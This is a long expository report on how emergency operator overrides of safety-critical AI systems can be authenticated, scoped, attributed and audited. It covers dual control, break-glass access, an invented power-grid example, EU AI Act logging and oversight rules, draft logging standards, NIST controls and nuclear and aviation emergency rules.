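# Authenticated, scoped and auditable operator actions in safety-critical AI systems

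## What makes an operator's emergency action governed

A safety-critical AI system has an AI component whose failure or misuse can injure people or disrupt an essential service. The operators who supervise such a system sometimes have to intervene because the software is about to do something harmful or has met conditions its designers did not foresee. An operator's command may prevent an accident, but it is also among the most dangerous commands the system accepts. It overrides limits that engineers set deliberately, and the operator often has to give it within seconds and under stress.

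Some organisations prepare a path for emergency commands in advance, with rules on who may use it, for what and for how long, and with a record that someone else checks afterwards. Others let anyone with the password issue them. A governed emergency action is an exceptional action that a person takes through a prepared path and that is authenticated, scoped, attributable and auditable. An uncontrolled manual intervention is one taken outside any such path or lacking at least one of those four properties. Much of the practice behind these terms comes from hospital record systems, large computing companies, banks and the military, and involves no AI. Many of the designs for AI systems are proposals from 2025 and 2026 that have had no field trial.

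### Operator actions, dual control and break-glass

An operator action is a human command that changes what a running system does, such as an override, a stop or a change of limits. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for AI systems that act in the physical world, describes several forms of human involvement. A person may have to approve every action before it starts, or only the high-risk ones. They may also pause or stop the machine at any time, take direct control, or only inspect the result. Inspection alone is not an operator action, since it changes nothing in the running system. Stopping a system can require a handover. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that some tasks have to pass to another system at shutdown. For example, something still has to steer the car when its driving software switches off.

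Dual control is a rule that an action takes effect only if two authorised people approve it. The best-known form is the two-person rule of American missile crews. In a Minuteman launch centre, both officers compare the code in a launch order with a sealed code from a safe that has two locks, and each officer can open only one of the locks. Each then turns a launch key. The key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both, and a crew in another launch centre has to turn its keys as well. Banks have a similar rule for transactions, called maker–checker: one employee enters a transaction and a different employee confirms it. Unlike the missile officers, who act at the same time, the checker reviews work that a colleague has finished. Dual control in software mostly resembles the bank's version. For example, Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* describes how staff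 who want access to production services (the live systems that customers use) may have to give a justification and find an approver.

A second person's approval adds little protection if that person cannot judge the first one's work. The *dual authorization* entry in the security glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, requires that each of the two be "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures". The approver must also be free to refuse. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on how Google limits its engineers' powers, warns that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over the desk. It advises making sure, before building the system, that people can say no.

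Dual control also slows the response. NIST guidance, reproduced in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and advises organisations to weigh the risk of requiring two people when public safety needs an immediate response. Not all proposals for AI systems allow for this risk. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) makes dual control mandatory for high-impact actions, but also requires that an authorised operator can override the system at any time. These requirements conflict if an operator needs to make an emergency stop and the second person is unavailable.

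Break-glass, the usual answer to that collision, is a prepared emergency path that grants normally withheld permissions in exchange for recording, alerts and later review. Part of the checking therefore happens after the action instead of before it. Barrett and colleagues trace the name to fire alarms that tell the user to break the glass in an emergency. *How to break access control in a controlled manner* (Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2006) describes such a path, designed for patient records at a hospital in Porto where more than 500 doctors used the system daily. A doctor without permission could still open a file after seeing a warning and giving a reason, and the software would notify a superior. Under the older method, which the designers had seen in use, a professional walked into the medical records room and read whatever was there, and the only risk was that somebody might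 notice and find it suspicious.

The Porto system, which was not yet fully in use when its paper was written, governed reading. An operator action changes equipment, so it is harder to decide how much an emergency permission should allow. Barrett and colleagues describe a break-glass mechanism that bypasses the authorisation system completely, because one of its uses is to repair that system after a bad update has locked everybody out. They restrict it to a small group of users and to special rooms with physical access controls, monitor it closely and test it regularly. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a narrower permission, in a design for checking commands that AI agents send to computing infrastructure. The software verifies the operator's cryptographic signature and carries out the override only if a separate emergency policy allows that change. For a power grid or a hospital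 ward, the narrower permission is plainly the better default, and the complete bypass should be reserved for when the access controls themselves have failed.

Many organisations have neither version and rely on standing privilege, a powerful permission that a person or account holds all the time. Attackers look for accounts with this kind of permanent power. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) disputes the common justification for them, that someone must be able to act at once in an outage, and proposes an emergency account with no permissions of its own, which can only request temporary ones from several approvers. Waiting for those approvals reintroduces the delay that standing privilege avoids. Google Cloud concedes that removing all access from the teams that keep services running may not be workable. Organisations have to decide beforehand how many approvers to require, based on how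 many minutes the emergency allows. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a draft architecture for AI agents, Sharma and Shah (2026) treat an absent approver as a failure and require the policy to specify a response, such as a timeout, another approver or a safe fallback.

### The four properties

An action is authenticated if the system has verified who is acting before it accepts the command. The federal definition that the State of Iowa uses in its policies covers users, processes and devices. That is too loose for an emergency override, because someone else may be sitting at a properly signed-in console. Without authentication, the record of an action may name the wrong person, even if the permission is narrow and an auditor reads the record. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a service that accepts a user name typed into a web address, which lets anyone claim to be the administrator.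 They distinguish authentication from authorisation, the later decision about whether that person may take a particular action. Emergency access must also be closed to AI agents. In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, the agents have no access to the break-glass credentials, so they cannot use the human path to lift their own limits.

A scoped permission allows only named operations on named targets for a limited time. Without a scope, an operator whose identity is verified and whose actions are reviewed may still control far more equipment than the emergency involves. A typing mistake can then affect all of it, and the review finds the mistake only after the damage is done. Barrett and colleagues show how easily ordinary maintenance can grant too much access. If a program updates a web server's settings through a general remote session, it can use the same session to stop the server permanently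 or read any data the server can read. The time limit protects against someone forgetting to revoke the permission. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) would let a duty engineer pause a city's control algorithm for at most four hours. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), on AI agents in computing infrastructure, also calls for narrow scopes and short-lived certificates in emergencies. In health records, *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) goes further and uses verified evidence of the emergency to determine what a clinician may open. But a scope can be too narrow. Emergencies are hard to list in advance, and an operator whose permission does not fit the emergency will look for another way to get access.

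Attributable means that the record ties the action to one person, and to any approver, rather than to a shared account. This can fail even where authentication works. For example, a gateway may check an operator's personal card but then forward the command under a single service account, so the controller stores only that account's name. Investigators can see what happened and when, but they don't know whom to ask why, and an operator under suspicion cannot show that a colleague gave the command. The US federal control for this, in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* (FedRAMP approves cloud services for government use), requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed the action. Operators remain responsible even when a superior tells them to act. The Clinicians Health Channel, a service of the Victorian government in Australia, lists a supervisor's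 request among the accepted reasons for breaking the glass but states that the user remains accountable.

The remaining property is auditability: someone independent of the actor can later reconstruct and judge the action from protected records. If only this property is missing, the right person took a limited action under their own name, but nobody can establish whether it was the right action. The record may have too little detail. Barrett and colleagues note that a log entry for the opening of an interactive session does not show what the user did in it, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that capture such sessions. A good record may also go unread. Ferreira and colleagues worried about managers who receive so many notifications that they stop checking them. Poor auditability also makes it harder for anyone harmed by the action to contest it. According to *Authorization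 Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a person contesting what an AI agent did has to reconstruct what was authorised, by whom and on what basis. Contesting an operator's override of an AI system requires at least as much.

### Why a log is not yet an audit record

An audit trail is the time-ordered record of actions and their context that an organisation keeps for later examination. Sharma and Shah write, "Audit is not identical to logs", and explain that logs are whatever an implementation outputs, while an audit record is evidence with requirements on retention, access, integrity and accountability. Computers write logs constantly, mostly to help with repairs. Often nobody in particular is responsible for them, the software overwrites old entries when space runs short, and any administrator can delete the rest.

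In a control room, the record of an emergency action needs an owner, who answers for its completeness, and a reviewer, with a date by which the review must happen. It also needs protected storage, ideally a tamper-evident log in which a reader can detect whether an entry was later altered or deleted, and a retention period, which should outlast any likely investigation or claim. US federal standards treat most of these as separate duties. For example, the audit standard of the U.S. Department of Education (2025) has one control for generating records and others for reviewing, protecting and retaining them. An organisation can therefore produce excellent records without doing the review, protection and retention that make them useful. Under FedRAMP's text on review, the organisation should set how often someone looks at the records, what counts as unusual, and who receives the findings.

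A record of an override should include the reason, the previous setting and the expiry, because nobody can judge the override without them. A record can lack all three and still meet the federal minimum set out in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, which requires the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of those involved. Newer proposals fill some of the gaps. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026), on the computers that run industrial machinery, adds safety checks, approvals, observations after the action and any reversal. *Spike-Killer* (2026), a pilot on one laptop in which a language model helped to diagnose slow performance, records the exact target and requested value, and keeps records of failed and refused actions.

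Sharma and Shah also want records of human decisions to include the information that the approver had in view. Reviewers may need this field most when the system has an AI component. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, and a reviewer can hardly tell it from reasonable trust without knowing what the screen showed at the time.

Barrett and colleagues look for a reviewer who understands the action and has the right objective. These requirements can conflict, because a teammate knows the work but may be the operator's friend. Google sends most break-glass reviews to the team concerned, since colleagues notice when someone keeps opening a resource they don't need. A central group that can compare teams searches for outside intruders. Where lives depend on the system, a colleague can supply the context, but someone from outside the shift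 should judge the action.

### One suspension, told twice

The following example is invented, including every name and number in it.

An AI controller in a regional grid control room monitors power lines and, when one overloads, disconnects some customers to protect the rest, which engineers call load shedding. At 18:42 on a winter evening, it announces that it will disconnect two feeders at Northfield substation in two minutes. One of them supplies a hospital, which technicians moved to that feeder in the afternoon during a cable repair. The controller's list of protected customers has not been updated since the morning. The operator on duty took the technicians' call and knows this.

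She opens the emergency panel, where her role allows her to suspend automatic shedding at a single substation for up to 15 minutes. The panel asks for her card and a reason. The shift supervisor reads the request at his own desk and approves it with his card. The audit trail then holds this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Ines Duarte, shift operator, personal card and PIN |
| Approver | Paul Reiter, shift supervisor, personal card and PIN, 18:43:05 |
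| Target | Automatic load shedding, Northfield substation only |
| Old setting | Automatic |
| New setting | Suspended |
| Reason | Hospital now on feeder 4; controller's list out of date |
| Start | 18:43:06 |
| Expiry | 18:58:06, with automatic return to the old setting |
| Software version | Controller 4.2.1; customer list of 06:00 that day |
| What the screen showed | "Line 7 at 108% of rating. Disconnect Northfield feeders 3 and 4 at 18:44:00. 12 MW. Priority: ordinary." |
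| Outcome | Controller shed 12 MW at Eastbrook instead; about 6,000 homes without power for 31 minutes; line 7 down to 97%; hospital supply uninterrupted; setting back to automatic at 18:58:06 |
| Reviewer | Karin Holm, network assurance, not on the shift; reviewed the next day; suspension justified; customer list to update after every feeder change |

The data desk corrects the customer list at 18:53, under a separate record, so the hospital is safe when the suspension expires. The reviewer can weigh the hospital against the 6,000 homes because the record includes both.

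Now suppose the same operator, on the same evening, goes straight to the controller's server. She logs in as "gridadmin", with a password seven people know, opens the configuration file, changes Northfield from "automatic" to "off" and restarts the controller. The hospital keeps its power, but the restart takes 50 seconds, during which no substation in the region has automatic shedding.

The only records left are a line in the server's log, with the account, console and login time, and a file with a new modification date. Seven people share the password, so the login doesn't identify the operator, and anyone who has the password can delete the log line. Nothing shows whether the supervisor approved the change or was even in the room. The file holds only the new value, and the restart has cleared the controller's announcement from the display. The setting has no expiry, so when another line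 overloads three weeks later, the controller skips Northfield. The operator then on duty cannot find out whether a colleague switched Northfield off on purpose, or whether it is safe to switch it on again.

A few questions tell the two versions apart, and an investigator can put them to any intervention:

- Who gave the command, and how did the system check this before accepting it?
- Did anyone else have to approve it, and could that person have refused?
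- What else could the operator have changed with the same permission?
- When did the change end, and did that depend on somebody remembering?
- What did the operator see at the time, and what reason did she give?
- Can the person who acted alter the record?
- Who outside the shift has reviewed it, and what did they conclude?

None of these depends on whether the operator was right to keep the hospital connected. She was right both times, and an uncontrolled intervention may technically be the best decision available. Approval doesn't prove that an action is right either. Missile officers match codes to establish that an order is genuine, without being asked whether it is wise. Ferreira and colleagues left a later analysis to decide whether a breach was justified or an intrusion, and the shared account provides very little evidence for that analysis. If the emergency panel had been out of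 order that evening, editing the file might have been the only way to keep the hospital supplied. The operator would then have done well to write down the old setting, the time and her reason, and to tell the supervisor before the shift ended.

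## What AI law and technical standards require

The European Union regulates how AI systems are overridden and stopped through the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act. Its rules on logs and human oversight apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Others are high-risk because they belong to products, such as medical devices and lifts, that are covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

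In the Act, "operator" means a provider, manufacturer, deployer, importer or distributor, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. The Act instead refers to the person at the controls as a natural person to whom the deployer has assigned human oversight.

### When the rules apply, and to which systems

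The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The amending regulation's recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, cite the late preparation of technical standards as a reason for the delay. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are still missing.

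Many control rooms may be unaffected by either date. A system that is on the market or in service before its date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. Utilities often keep control equipment for decades, so a private grid company that starts using a controller in November 2027 could run it through the 2030s without having to meet the logging rules.

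The amendments also narrowed the range of products to which the Act's articles on logs and oversight apply directly. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that AI-enabled machinery has moved to Section B of Annex I, which also contains the laws on cars, aircraft and trains. Those articles do not apply directly to Section B products. For machinery, the European Commission must write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation, with effect from 2 August 2028. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law protects people at least as well. Article 26, which requires deployers to keep logs, is not among the articles it may limit.

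AI that only optimises performance or adds convenience does not count as a "safety component" unless its failure could endanger health and safety. The high-risk rules may therefore not cover software that schedules pumps to save electricity, but they probably cover software that disconnects customers to protect an overloaded line.

### Logs, overrides and stop buttons

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the rule on record-keeping. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to capture events that help to identify when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. It must also support the provider's monitoring after the sale and the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation. Article 12 contains no general list of events, so the provider has to work out which ones serve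 these purposes.

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers some discretion.

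Article 14 does not govern how a system checks an operator's identity, how long an override lasts or whether anyone records a reason for it. The lack of an identity check is partly sensible for an emergency stop, because when a machine is about to injure someone, a button that anyone can use is safer than one that requires a card. This argument is much weaker for an override that keeps a system running with a protection switched off, because the wrong person may use it or everyone may forget to end it.

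Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter their use or behaviour. A provider can hardly meet this requirement without some kind of login, but a shared password may be enough.

Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change that period. Six months is short for logs of an emergency action, since an injured person may bring a claim years later.

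Deployers' oversight duties also include suspending a system when risks or malfunctions arise, according to VDE, the German association for electrical engineering. The Act can therefore require an organisation to take an emergency action while leaving it to decide how to authorise the person who carries it out.

### Two people for an identification

Article 14(5) is the closest the Act comes to dual control. It covers remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by, for example, comparing their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule resembles maker–checker in a bank, except that both people check the system's output. The Act does not require a second person to approve switching the system off or lowering its matching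 threshold.

Article 12(3) requires the logs of these systems to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and, under point (d), the identity of the people who verified the result.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* contains the lawmakers' explanation. The two people may belong to the same organisation or to different ones, and one of them may be the person using the system. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and "it could be sufficient" that the system automatically records the separate verifications in its logs. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duty of its own. The natural reading is that an automatic log entry can replace a signed form, while both people still have to do the checking.

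A log entry with two names and two times is good evidence of who confirmed the match. It is weaker evidence that they confirmed it separately, since the second person may have seen the first one's answer or clicked without looking. An auditor would also need to know what was on each person's screen, but Article 12(3) does not require the log to record this or their reasons.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 12(3)(d) requires the log to name the people who carry out the verification in Article 14(5), so it is unclear whether the log must still name an officer who checks a match alone under this exemption.

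### Whether anyone must record who overrode a grid controller

Article 12(3)(d) of the EU AI Act is the only point in Article 12 that requires a log to identify people, and it covers only remote biometric identification. If the grid controller from the Northfield example is a high-risk system and its operator suspends load shedding to protect the hospital, Article 12 does not require the log to identify that operator.

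The log probably has to show the suspension, because the operator has found a situation in which the system may present a risk, and Article 12(2) requires the log to cover events relevant to identifying such situations. The utility also needs the information for its own monitoring. If an operator switches a protection off for weeks, that might even be a substantial modification, provided the original conformity assessment did not foresee the change and it affects the system's compliance.

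A duty to record the operator's name is harder to derive, because the AI Act as currently worded doesn't expressly require an AI system in critical infrastructure to record who overrode it. The name is arguably relevant to monitoring, since a provider who wants to know why its controller failed has to ask the person who intervened. But the utility could often find that person in the shift roster from a recorded workplace and time, and an authority can recognise a worrying pattern of overrides without names. The lawmakers also required identification for biometric systems and left it out for other uses, which counts against a general duty, although Article 12(3) only sets a minimum for biometric systems and doesn't restrict what other logs may contain. Courts have had no occasion to decide the question because the rules don't yet apply.

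The AI Act may still require personal operator accounts indirectly, because deployers have to follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions tell utilities to give every operator a personal account, the utilities are legally required to do so. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires energy and water companies, among others, to have access-control policies and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. It is a better legal basis for requiring authentication than the AI Act, although it has no specific rule on overriding AI. Individual sectors may have stricter rules for emergencies.

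Even a clear duty to log overrides would leave some unrecorded, because Article 12 of the EU AI Act concerns what the AI system records automatically. An operator who edits a configuration file on the server or opens a circuit breaker by hand acts outside the software, so the system's log may show only a restart or a change in the readings.

The duty to report serious incidents would not reliably fill this gap. Under the Act, a disruption of critical infrastructure is a serious incident only if it is serious and irreversible. If a mistaken override cuts power to a district for half an hour and nobody is seriously harmed, the provider may not have to report it, and no authority may ever ask who gave the command.

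### Draft standards for logs and oversight

Technical standards could settle some of these details. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows a European standard cited in the EU's *Official Journal* is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has been cited so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the two European standards bodies had published it, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has since cited it, so providers that follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17. That article covers the provider's internal management and does not replace the rules on logs and oversight.

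The European draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, and its planned publication date is 30 May 2027. According to its cover, it is not a European Standard and may change without notice. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that speeds up publication by skipping the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leaving the comments for the next version. If the logging draft follows this procedure, a gap pointed out in 2026 could remain in the first edition.

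The public part of the draft focuses on how the system behaves. It treats traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The example events are changes in sensor readings and other inputs, performance, security status and data quality. The list is open, but it does not mention human overrides. In the table of contents, also shown in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the clause "Natural persons involved in review" appears only under remote biometric identification, so the draft follows the Act on this point. The draft may be stricter than the Act on retention. Where a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider has to plan to keep logs until someone can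 identify and attribute the harm, which may take much longer than six months.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) is the draft international standard that national bodies voted on between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives a "user override event" as an example of an event type, and a log entry can include a source identifier that shows which component, system or user generated it. The draft defines a controller as an authorised human or other external agent that exercises control over the system, and requires logging of relevant events that controllers cause or observe. The technical documentation must specify any interaction with human controllers. One clause covers logging triggered by human oversight, and another covers the information that every entry requires.

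These provisions get closer to attribution than the AI Act does, but they don't guarantee it. An entry "can" but need not include a source identifier, which may refer to a component or a shared account instead of a person. The draft also allows users to create override entries by hand, but these depend on the operator's memory and honesty, and are likely to be missing when the operator has done something wrong. The draft recommends timestamps without requiring them, though any timestamp must be accurate enough for its purpose. The organisation must identify what is needed to protect the log's integrity and confidentiality. This draft and the European one also define a process for removing identities from data. This can protect staff and customers when a company shares its logs, but an investigator needs a version that still identifies the operator.

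*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had since reached the stage of final draft international standard and that neither logging standard was finished. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it as a final draft. The project entry in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, already uses the designation ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but the draft on sale there is the 2025 version. The European adoption is planned for publication on 14 June 2027. Changes to the final text could affect companies in Europe, because prEN 18229-1 makes some or all of ISO/IEC 24970 a requirement by referring to it. If the final text required a personal identifier for each override, prEN 18229-1 could incorporate that rule even though Article 12 lacks it.

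The override function is covered in a separate document, prEN 18229-3. According to the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), it has clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, moving the system to a safe state, the time available to react, testing for automation bias, and cases in which no human can intervene in real time. The clause on keeping reviewers independent again appears under remote biometric identification. DIN accepted comments until 7 October 2026. A provider will have to combine this document with the logging standards. An override button built to one standard could produce a poor record under another unless engineers design the button and its logging together.

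### NIST's controls and the protection of model weights

American federal standards deal more directly with the person who acts. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 catalogues security and privacy controls for information systems, with or without AI. Federal agencies select controls from it and fill in the details it leaves open, such as which actions a control covers.

Control AC-3(2) requires dual authorisation, NIST's term for dual control, for privileged commands or other actions that the organisation names. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people when safety needs an immediate response, but it does not exempt emergencies or prescribe an alternative. Because the organisation chooses the actions, it can require two people for a permanent change of limits and allow one person to make an emergency stop. AC-3(2) is optional in practice, since none of NIST's three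 baselines (the starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems) includes it.

AC-6(9), part of the moderate and high baselines, requires the system to log the execution of privileged functions, meaning actions that ordinary users may not perform. An operator's override of an AI controller would normally count as such a function, so the system would have to log it. A separate control, AU-3, governs what the entry contains, including the identity of those involved, but that identity may be a shared account. IA-2(5), in the high baseline, addresses this by requiring people to authenticate individually before they use a shared account.

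The strongest rule on attribution is NIST's non-repudiation control, AU-10, which is part of the high baseline. It requires irrefutable evidence of who performed an action, so that nobody can credibly deny it later. NIST mentions digital signatures as one technique. The organisation chooses which actions the control covers, and these can include approvals. A utility that listed both "suspend load shedding" and "approve a suspension" would have proof of what the operator and the supervisor each did. If it listed only the sending of messages, it could comply with AU-10 without having that proof for an override.

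NIST also has an equivalent of break-glass, AC-3(10), which provides for an audited override of access controls by roles and under conditions that the organisation defines, such as a threat to human life. It is not in any baseline either. AC-2(2), which is in the moderate and high baselines, requires the system to automatically remove or disable emergency accounts after a set period. That limits how long the operator can use the account, but any setting changed through it stays changed unless the software restores it separately.

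*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 draft, applies dual authorisation to model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards. Dual authorisation prevents one employee, or an intruder with one employee's credentials, from approving an action on the weights without a second person.

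Dual control is easier to require for copying model weights than for operating a power grid, because copying is rarely urgent and a company can usually wait for a second person. Replacing the weights of a model that is controlling equipment can be urgent, since engineers may need to return to an older version quickly after a faulty update. If the older weights are already on the machine and the company has approved them in advance, one person could make the switch in an emergency, while exporting weights or installing new ones would still require two people.

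### The four properties compared

The table shows what each text requires for an operator action. It covers only the public parts of the two European drafts, and the NIST rows describe each control on its own.

| Text | Authenticated | Scoped | Attributable | Auditable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems in general | Implied by cybersecurity rules | Omitted | Omitted | Partly required: logs and retention |
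| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Implied | Omitted for operator actions | Required for people who verify a match | Partly required: minimum log contents |
| prEN 18229-1 (draft) | No rule shown | No rule shown | Clause on reviewers of biometric matches only | Partly required: event logs, longer retention for irreversible harm |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (2025 draft) | "Authorized" controllers, no method shown | No rule shown | Optional: an entry can identify the user | Partly required: logs, integrity needs; timestamps recommended |
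| NIST AC-3(2), also as SL5 applies it to weights | Presupposed for both people | Partly required: named actions, no time limit | Omitted | Omitted |
| NIST AC-6(9) | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Partly required: log of privileged functions |
| NIST AU-10 | Presupposed | Omitted | Required for named actions | Partly required: proof of who acted |

These texts are weakest on scope, mainly because the AI Act gives people the power to override without requiring any limit on the targets or duration of an override. None of the texts by itself requires someone outside the shift to judge each emergency override afterwards. A utility that buys an AI controller can require both the limits and the review in the contract, along with an individual account for each operator and a field for the operator's reason. It should also ask the provider to include these requirements in the instructions for use,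 because the AI Act then obliges the utility's staff to follow them.

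## Emergency rules in nuclear power, process plants, aviation, health care and automated driving

Several older laws specify more precisely than the EU AI Act when someone may break a normal rule in an emergency, who may do it and who must be told. Most of these laws concern systems without AI. Germany's law on driverless vehicles is the most relevant because it requires records of human intervention in an automated system.

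### Breaking a reactor's licence conditions

An American nuclear plant must follow its licence, including its technical specifications, which set operating limits and list the safety equipment that must be working. These specifications cannot cover every accident. In July 1982, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted 5–0 to propose a rule for emergencies, according to Chilk's *Staff Requirements* (1982), a memorandum by its secretary. The final rule followed in April 1983.

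The US federal rule 10 CFR 50.54(x) (eCFR, June 2026 text) lets a licence holder take "reasonable action" in an emergency that departs from a licence condition or technical specification. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection can be "immediately apparent". The second condition presumably protects operators from hindsight, so a departure would remain lawful even if an engineer found a lawful alternative a week later, provided nobody could readily have seen that alternative at the time.

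The rule doesn't specify equipment or a time limit. It permits whatever the emergency immediately requires, until an action within the licence would be enough. That suits an accident nobody has planned for, but someone has to judge afterwards whether the operators stayed within the permission. The emergency panel in the Northfield example, by contrast, would have refused a request outside its limits. eCFR's *Conditions of licenses* makes an operator's personal licence non-transferable and limits it to one facility and the controls it specifies, but the licence doesn't verify who is at the console.

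Paragraph (y) requires a licensed senior operator to approve the departure before anyone carries it out. At a plant that has permanently shut down, a certified fuel handler may also approve it. The NRC defines a senior operator as someone who holds a personal licence to work the controls and to direct other operators.

One person can take this decision alone, although the rule looks like dual control. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft clarification, explains that the senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may decide. If someone higher in the chain of command is available, the decision passes to that person, who needs neither a senior operator's licence nor the agreement of anyone who has one. Some people in the industry had questioned this because a security plan template approved by NRC staff in 2004 had the emergency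 director obtain a senior operator's approval. The NRC replied that plants may adopt the stricter procedure but need not. NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* lists the final version under 29 October 2008.

The NRC's interpretation saves time and keeps the chain of command clear, but it also allows a manager who isn't qualified to run the reactor to override its safety limits alone. The template protects better against technical mistakes, and a plant that has a minute to get the second opinion has good reason to keep it.

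eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (July 2026 text) requires the plant to notify the NRC of any deviation from its technical specifications under 50.54(x) as soon as practical, and within one hour. If the plant has declared one of the official emergency classes, it reports that instead, within an hour of the declaration. During the event, it must also immediately report any worsening, the results of its assessments, how well its measures are working and any plant behaviour its staff do not understand. It must keep a line open if the NRC asks. The NRC's experts can therefore question a decision while there may still be time to reverse it. The plant must also include the deviation in a licensee event report, according to eCFR.

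These duties have gaps. Section 50.54(x) permits departures from technical specifications and other licence conditions, but the one-hour rule mentions only technical specifications. A departure from another licence condition may therefore need to be reported within the hour only if it also led to an emergency declaration. The notification rule does not require the plant to name the person who approved the departure. Section 50.54(t) requires people with no direct responsibility for the emergency preparedness programme to review all of it, including its drills and procedures, at least every 24 months, but they need not examine each departure.

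A plant cannot use 50.54(x) merely to avoid an inconvenient shutdown. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes a separate arrangement under which the NRC may choose not to enforce a requirement during a temporary breach, if compliance would force an unnecessary shutdown or power reduction without a corresponding benefit to health and safety. Paragraph (dd) of 50.54 allows departures in a national security emergency when they are immediately needed for objectives that the national command authority designates through the NRC. The approval rule in paragraph (y) and the one-hour report refer only to paragraph (x), so neither expressly covers these departures, and the NRC would know the objective but not necessarily what the plant had done to meet it.

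Part 53, a new set of rules for commercial reactors, keeps the emergency permission and the requirement for prior approval. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* also allows "generally licensed reactor operators", who staff what Part 53 calls self-reliant-mitigation facilities, to give that approval. According to eCFR, Part 53 also keeps the one-hour report. It allows plants to send their four-hour and eight-hour reports, but not the one-hour report, by means other than the emergency notification system.

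The older rules may soon change. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC proposed on 1 July 2026 to rewrite large parts of its reactor regulations, and that its chairman expects the commission to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. In a separate project, the NRC has planned to drop some notifications of "nonemergency events". That category covers everything short of a declared emergency class, so it includes the one-hour report, even though that report concerns emergency actions.

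### Pilots, process plants and patient records

The US rule for pilots, 14 CFR 91.3, involves much less procedure. The pilot in command has final authority over the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general operating rules in Part 91 as far as the emergency requires. The pilot doesn't need anyone's approval, and an emergency such as an engine fire would leave little time to get it. The pilot must submit a written report only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one, but the FAA may never ask about a deviation that nobody on the ground notices.

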